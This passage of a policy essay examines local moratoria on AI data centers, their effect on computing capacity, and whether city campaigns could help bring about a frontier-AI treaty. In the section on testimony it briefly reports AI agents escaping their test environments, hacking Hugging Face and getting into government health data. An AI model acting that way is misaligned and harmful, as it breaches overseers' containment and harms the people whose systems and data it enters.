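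Residents had more success against a single project. After a public backlash, a developer gave up its plan to buy the former *Star Tribune* printing plant, which is next to apartment buildings in the North Loop neighborhood.

### What residents object to

Polls show that 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their own communities, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, the law firm McGuireWoods' advice to developers. This figure does not distinguish people who dislike AI from those who would object to any large industrial building nearby.

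More specific evidence suggests that most objections are about data centers' local effects. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local opposition, found in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* that the main motives were local. Common themes included utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Introl, a company that works on data centers, says in its blog post *The $64 Billion Backlash* that opponents mentioned water in more than 40 percent of contested projects. Electricity use and rates came second, followed by noise.

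Neither list includes the danger that advanced AI might escape human control, and there is no reliable figure for how often residents raise it. Some probably do, since reporters in Seattle and Minneapolis connected the opposition to a wider backlash against AI. But a person who fears superintelligence has good reason to talk about water at a zoning hearing, because the council can act on water. The lists may therefore understate how many opponents worry about AI.

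These motives matter because a developer can satisfy many local objections without building less computing capacity. It can pay for its own grid connection, install quieter cooling or choose a site farther from homes. None of these changes would satisfy someone who wants an international agreement to limit frontier AI.

### How much construction the limits have delayed

Data Center Watch estimated that developers had canceled or shelved $18 billion worth of projects over two years amid local opposition, and that another $46 billion worth had been delayed. The group sells reports on the political risks of data center projects, so it benefits if investors think those risks are large. McGuireWoods repeated the $64 billion total in August 2026 but attributed it to more than 100 local bans and restrictions. The original report attributed it to opposition by residents and activists, which can stop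 a project without any new law. The *Washington Examiner* puts the total since 2024 at more than $160 billion.

Dollar totals are also hard to convert into computing capacity. Stargate, a project involving OpenAI and Oracle, has a budget of $500 billion for about 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The published cost of Meta's Louisiana campus is a little over $10 billion per gigawatt, perhaps because it leaves out most of the chips. $64 billion would buy about 1.3 gigawatts at Stargate's price and about 6 at Meta's.

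SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries, avoided this problem by checking individual projects and measuring them in gigawatts. Developers had planned about 21 gigawatts in areas with moratoria, but the firm expected delays to only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most moratoria didn't cover the project's site, permit or timeline. The Seattle projects that had already applied are an example. Inver Grove Heights, a suburb in Minnesota, exempted a project from its moratorium because the project was already in development, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights exempts data center project from city moratorium* (2026).

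SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts of new capacity to come online in 2027. The 2.3 gigawatts it expected local moratoria to delay are about 6 percent of that, or roughly three weeks of construction at the 2027 rate. Seattle's five original proposals together amounted to only 1 percent. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* reported that officials in Box Elder County, Utah, recently approved a 9-gigawatt campus despite local opposition. Residents are collecting signatures for a referendum. Blocking the project would stop almost four times as much capacity as SemiAnalysis expected all the local moratoria to delay.

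The true effect is probably somewhat larger than 2.3 gigawatts. The estimate leaves out a pause by the Texas environmental regulator, and because it covers only known projects, it misses those that developers never proposed because they expected a fight. Such cases may be becoming more common, since Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that local governments increasingly pass rules before any developer arrives. SemiAnalysis's customers may also prefer to hear that construction is on schedule. But the effect would have to be several times larger to slow the industry much.

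Electricity and equipment shortages may be a bigger constraint than local opposition. In February, a report by the data firm Sightline Climate found that as many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays. Up to 11 gigawatts of planned capacity showed no signs of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Community opposition was only one cause, along with limited power supplies and a shortage of grid equipment.

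### Whether projects move elsewhere

A local moratorium may only push the developer to build in the next county. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that wants a federal moratorium, acknowledges this problem in *Bans and Moratoriums*, warning that developers may turn to neighboring states with weaker rules. Frontier AI is especially easy to relocate because a company can train a model in Louisiana and sell it in Seattle.

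It is unclear how often projects have moved. Data Center Watch counted a project as blocked if it failed in one place, but the company might have built the same capacity elsewhere. Some of the $18 billion may therefore represent no loss of computing. In the areas SemiAnalysis examined, most developers had no need to move, because the moratoria did not affect their projects.

Developers have a harder time moving elsewhere if neighboring governments act together. Federal Way and Burien, both near Seattle, have passed similar moratoria (Josie, 2026, *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers*). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). A developer looking for several gigawatts also needs a large site with enough power, which leaves far fewer than 39,000 places to choose from. But nearly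 99 percent of local governments have no moratorium, and a few willing counties could host a large share of the country's frontier AI.

The Brookings article *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* correctly argues that slowing construction will not stop the demand for computing power. A serious shortage of sites could still leave AI companies with less computing power than they want, but the local moratoriums are too few and too short to cause such a shortage.

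No developer is known to have moved a project abroad because of an American moratorium, and developers have little reason to do so while most American counties are open to them. A nationwide moratorium, by contrast, would give companies a strong incentive to build in other countries, although they would still need electricity there and, for the most advanced American chips, sometimes an export license. Preventing that would take an agreement between governments, which the residents who object to noise and electricity bills have mostly not asked for.

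### State and federal moves to override cities

States give cities their zoning powers and can take them back, and some current state proposals would make local rules stricter. A Georgia bill would prohibit local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028, even where the council wanted one. The bill had not passed by 8 June 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it. On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*.

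New York acted five weeks after Seattle, but its legislators were considering a moratorium before Seattle voted. Seattle's influence on its own state is also uncertain. On 30 November Governor Bob Ferguson of Washington announced a plan to regulate data centers and end a tax break worth $25 million a year. The rules under discussion would protect other customers from higher electricity rates, make data centers report their power and water use, and stop public agencies from signing secrecy agreements about projects. Ferguson did not support the three-year statewide moratorium that environmental justice groups want.

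Ferguson's plan resembles a bill that failed in the state Senate earlier in 2026 after heavy lobbying by Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026). The legislature considered that bill before Seattle's five proposals became public in April, so Seattle's moratorium did not start the state's effort. However, the public anger behind the moratorium may have helped revive the idea.

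The main federal attempts at pre-emption have targeted laws about AI rather than zoning. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to pre-empt them. The order could not override those laws by itself. Under the order, the proposed legislation would not pre-empt state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general reforms to permitting. Federal legislation of this kind would threaten an ordinance like Bloomington's much more than a moratorium like Seattle's.

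In November 2026 the Senate approved a bill to speed up permitting reviews and make data centers pay energy costs, according to an MPR News headline. Approval by one chamber does not make the bill law, and faster reviews might not affect a city's zoning power.

National politicians have noticed the opposition, since data centers became a major issue in the 2026 midterm elections. They have mostly responded with proposals on electricity prices, water and permits, which are the things residents complained about. No American or foreign negotiator is known to have cited the opposition in talks about AI.

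## Which routes worked, and whether they suit a frontier AI treaty

Most people who oppose a data center want lower bills or less noise. An international agreement on frontier AI would be a much larger demand, because governments would have to limit research that their own companies are racing to finish.

### What a treaty would have to contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a complete draft treaty. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The drafters concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would lose money, but they think a race to superintelligence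 would be worse.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty ideas published since 2023, makes a milder proposal. Developers using more than a certain amount of computation would have to pass audits, and a network of national safety institutes could pause a project if its risks were unacceptable.

Both proposals require governments to know who has the chips, and Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that they can. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, the American company Nvidia designs most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them. Large data centers are also visible from space, and the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images.

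Miotti founded ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, so he has an interest in making enforcement look feasible. But he also warns that enforcement will get harder, because within a few years better algorithms and more efficient chips could let someone build superintelligence with too little equipment for anyone to notice. A treaty that capped computation would probably have to keep lowering the cap.

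### Where the efforts stand

One American bill would make pursuing such a treaty official US policy. Sanders and Casar's bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could get 20 years in prison. The United States would also have to pursue international agreements, work with allies and use policies such as export controls to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence.

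The bill defines superintelligence broadly, as any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that someone could easily modify to do so. Bloomington's ordinance applied only to technology that vastly outperforms any human. On the day Senator Bernie Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The bill might therefore ban products that companies already sell, which would make it harder to pass as well as harder to evade.

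Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Democrats won both houses in November, but unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto the bill. Even if it became law, the president would still conduct any negotiations.

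Sanders had already proposed linking data centers to other countries' AI policies. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 25 March, would bar developers from building large AI data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, those laws would have to include federal safety reviews and a right for communities to approve projects. The bill would also restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. It has not advanced since March.

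In Europe, governments and companies have made voluntary promises. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed the Paris Call on 9 November, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States and China are not on the list. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training, but did not agree on when they would have to. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought the agreement was too weak.

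Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Governments could make those baselines strict enough to restrict development, but nobody has negotiated them yet.

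In September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The American government is opposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that week that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At the same meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

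The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty is mainly about protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national defense and generally does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use, so it would do little to restrict a laboratory training a new model.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Even binding rules would cover only weapons, so companies could keep developing more capable general-purpose models.

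The United States and China have agreed to much less than a treaty. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

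Of these efforts, only the two Sanders bills would directly restrict frontier development. The data center bill would limit the supply of computing power, and the superintelligence bill would ban the technology.

### How far each route got

For each local route, the table shows the case in which it got furthest. "Compliance" here means how a treaty worked once it was in force.

| Route | Case that got furthest | Furthest point reached | Evidence of influence |
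|---|---|---|---|
| Mass local votes | New Zealand's nuclear-free zones | National policy | Moderate: the zones probably made it harder for Labour to drop its promise |
| Control of a site or port | Kobe's certificate rule | Compliance | Fairly strong: American warships stayed away for fifty years |
| Purchasing and investment | Massachusetts's Burma law | National debate | Strong for the trade dispute it caused, weak for any change of policy |
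| Testimony | The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki at the International Court of Justice | International debate | Good that one dissenting judge listened, weak for any effect on the ruling |
| Local trial of a rule | Irvine's ban on ozone-destroying chemicals | National debate, possibly national policy | Weak: federal law later included similar measures, but other places had them too |
| A network's seat in talks | City networks and the Paris Agreement | Treaty text | Moderate, for phrases that oblige nobody to do anything |
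| Endorsement of a proposed treaty | City appeals for the nuclear ban and a fossil fuel treaty | National debate | Weak: no government is known to have joined or backed either because of its cities |

Massachusetts's Burma law was a state law, and no city's purchasing rule has had as much diplomatic effect. The two most successful routes changed little in the treaties. The alliance stayed the same after Kobe kept ships out of its port, and the climate networks won recognition but no new powers.

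### Votes and the politicians who need them

Local votes worked best when a party that might win power already agreed with them and could act without another country's consent. New Zealand's Labour Party met both conditions. Reagan opposed a freeze and could not freeze Soviet weapons on his own, so the American town votes mostly changed what he said.

Frontier AI partly meets the first condition. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both oppose data centers, so the issue does not divide neatly along party lines. This could help in the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. But neither major American party has promised to ban superintelligence the way New Zealand Labour promised to ban nuclear ships. Most local votes have also been about data centers, and a senator could satisfy many of those voters by supporting cheaper electricity.

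The second condition is harder to meet. A national ban in the United States could stop several of the world's leading AI developers, so it would matter much more than New Zealand's. But it would not stop developers in China.

Time may also be short. New Zealand took almost four years to go from its first council zone to refusing an American ship, and more than six to pass the national law. If Miotti is right, a campaign that took that long might win its treaty after enforcement had become impossible.

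Employees might influence an AI developer more than a distant town council could. At the Valsella landmine factory, unions that supported a ban weakened the argument that Italy had to protect their members' jobs, and employees refused to let the company sell its designs. Cappelletti reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. These employees have not refused to work, but a refusal by many of them would be expensive for their employers, because there are only a few frontier developers and they compete for the same specialists.

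### Sites, chips and permits

Kobe could keep warships out because it ran the port and Japan's government let the rule stand. Frontier AI also depends on physical sites, and American councils can often refuse a data center. But refusing one doesn't keep the model out of a town the way Kobe's rule kept warships out of its port. Residents can still use the model over the internet, and the developer can look for another county.

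The supply of chips is harder to move. ASML is based in Veldhoven, a Dutch town of about 45,000 people, so a local refusal to let the company expand could affect AI companies worldwide. But Veldhoven would be opposing its most important employer, and the Dutch government could probably overrule it. A shortage of ASML's machines would also affect chips for phones and ordinary computers. So the council is unlikely to block an expansion, even if it is worried about AI.

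Local control of sites could be more useful for enforcing a treaty. Inspectors would want to know where the large data centers are, how much electricity they use and whether they are growing. Building departments and public utilities already have some of this information. For example, four companies told Seattle's utility about their plans before applying for permits.

Cities could start by requiring data centers to disclose their electricity use as a condition of a permit, which they could justify as ordinary planning. Sanders's data center bill would go further by requiring the Energy Department to publish detailed quarterly reports and giving it the power to inspect sites and subpoena records. Permit records cannot show what a company is training on its chips, so treaty inspectors would still need access to the machines, but the records could help them find buildings that a company had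 not declared.

### Purchasing, testimony and local trials

A boycott works when a supplier needs the customer's business and the customer can buy elsewhere. Several companies sell similar AI models, so most cities could switch. But city contracts are probably too small a part of the market to make a company give up frontier research. Oakland's rules did not make SAIC give up its nuclear weapons work, even when a contract was at stake.

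A city could make a smaller demand by preferring suppliers that let independent experts evaluate their models and publish the results. Developers that signed the Paris Call have already promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", so this would give them some commercial reason to keep a vague promise. It would not limit what they could build. A rule meant to punish companies for building frontier models would be more vulnerable in court, especially if Congress had passed its own law on the subject, as it had on Burma.

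Testimony depends on the witness knowing something that the decision-makers cannot easily learn elsewhere. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki could describe what nuclear weapons had done to their cities. No mayor can yet describe a comparable disaster caused by AI, and a treaty meant to prevent one should be in place before it happens.

Smaller incidents could still produce useful witnesses. The Center on International Cooperation describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister said that one of OpenAI's agents had got into government health data. If an agent broke into a city's hospital or water system, the mayor could tell legislators how it happened and what it cost. That testimony would probably help win rules on reporting incidents sooner than it would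 help win a ban on superintelligence.

A local trial needs something to regulate and has to produce results before negotiators decide. Irvine had plenty of companies using CFCs, but its law took effect just after the London meeting ended. Bloomington's ban would have given negotiators even less evidence, since there would be nothing to enforce until someone built a superintelligence.

Incident reporting would be easier to try. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that countries need a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. The United States and China have a channel for such reports but have not publicly defined which incidents to report through it. A city could require its AI suppliers to report failures and learn within a year which definitions were clear and which led to many trivial reports. The lessons would be limited because a city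 is more likely to see a program wrongly deny someone benefits than to see a laboratory lose control of a model.

### Access to talks and endorsements

City networks needed twenty years of access to climate negotiators to get their wording into the Paris Agreement. No comparable negotiations on a frontier AI treaty exist yet.

The nearest equivalent is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states attended its first session in Geneva this summer (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Cities could ask the organizers to recognize local governments, and might well succeed. The American and Chinese governments are unlikely to invite cities into their own dialogue. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that those delegations combine senior officials with technical experts,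 and that the talks remain a modest exchange of technical practice. Cities would probably have better access to the UN dialogue, but it is less likely than the US-China talks to restrict frontier development.

Endorsements are most useful for a treaty that a few willing governments can start. The landmine ban took effect without the United States, Russia or China, and countries that joined could still clear their own minefields. A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would leave most leading developers free to continue their work, and its members would be in danger if one of those developers lost control of its system.

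A smaller group could matter if it included the Netherlands and Japan, which both signed the Paris Call and make equipment that advanced chip factories depend on. If they restricted exports to every frontier developer, they could slow the growth of computing power even without American or Chinese consent. But both are American allies, and neither has shown any sign of wanting to do this. An endorsement campaign would therefore have to persuade the American government, which the ICAN Cities Appeal has so far failed to do.

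Local campaigners have even less influence over the Chinese government. City diplomacy in China follows national policy, so a Chinese city is unlikely to call for a ban on superintelligence unless the national government wants one. American activists had the same problem with Soviet towns in the 1980s, and the biggest change in Soviet policy came only when Gorbachev took power.

American votes could affect China indirectly. Chinese leaders may doubt that the United States would keep an agreement after its next election, and broad local support for the agreement would give them a reason to trust the United States a little more. The American climate coalitions are only weak evidence for this, since other governments had their own reasons to stay in the Paris Agreement.

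### How many Bloomingtons it would take

Bloomington has about 80,000 residents, or 0.024 percent of the US population of roughly 340 million. Dave Rollo, who wrote its ordinance, hopes that about 350 cities will pass similar laws. If those cities were all the size of Bloomington, they would have 28 million residents, about 8 percent of the country. If they averaged 300,000 residents, the share would be 31 percent.

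New Zealand's nuclear-free zones covered about 61 percent of its population in 1984. The same share of Americans is about 207 million people. Covering them would take almost 2,600 cities the size of Bloomington, or 350 cities averaging 593,000 residents, and only about 30 American cities are that large.

Rollo's target is closer to what the nuclear freeze campaign achieved. More than 370 city councils endorsed a freeze, and the House passed a nonbinding resolution for one, but the United States never adopted a freeze. An AI campaign of the same size could hope for a similar vote in Congress, but it would need something more to get a treaty.

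As in New Zealand, these percentages count residents rather than supporters. Akaroa's councillors at least had a petition from most of the county's adults. Bloomington's resolution shows what nine council members thought, so a senator can infer much less from it about how people will vote.

The cities' locations also matter. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate if every senator votes, so its supporters must come from at least 34 states. A campaign with 350 cities concentrated in California and the Northeast would cover millions of people but influence relatively few senators. The same number of cities spread evenly, with seven in each state, could influence many more senators even if they had fewer residents.

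### Objections to campaigning locally

Some critics would say that symbolic votes replace harder work. A campaign can spend months on a council resolution and never speak to the senator who would vote on a treaty. Hirokazu Miyazaki found that many councils did little after passing their resolutions on nuclear weapons. The best counterexample is New Zealand, where campaigners often responded to a council's refusal by going door to door, which gave them signatures and local groups they could use in national politics.

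That reply holds only if the campaign includes the canvassing. Persuading a sympathetic council to pass a model resolution may take one meeting and recruit no one. Campaigners could judge a local vote by how many people it recruited to contact their senators afterwards.

A second worry is that hundreds of different local rules would encourage Congress to replace them with one weak federal law, which AI companies would have good reason to request. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in September Trump brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. His administration might want a federal law that required little more.

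But Congress does not always give industry the pre-emption it wants. The Senate voted by large majorities against restricting local ozone rules in 1990 and state AI laws in 2025. Campaigners for a treaty also need a national law eventually, because other governments will not negotiate with 350 cities. What that law requires therefore matters more to them than whether it replaces local ones. In the meantime, local resolutions carry little risk of pre-emption because they don't regulate anyone.

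The hardest objection to answer is that local pressure affects only open societies. Voters in Seattle can delay a data center, while residents of a Chinese city have much less power to stop one. If local campaigns slowed American companies and nobody slowed their Chinese competitors, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer.

Campaigners can reply by asking for a mutual limit that each side can verify, as the freeze did. Bloomington's resolution did not clearly make an American moratorium depend on other countries. The Sanders-Casar bill would also start with a domestic ban, but it would use export controls against developers abroad. Sanders's data center bill would give other countries a reason to pass similar laws, because they would otherwise lose access to American hardware. China might make more of its own chips instead.

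A local resolution could avoid this problem by asking the president to discuss a mutual, verified limit in the new dialogue with China. That request would not slow any American company while the two governments negotiated. However, the dialogue's announced agenda is mostly about testing models and reporting incidents.
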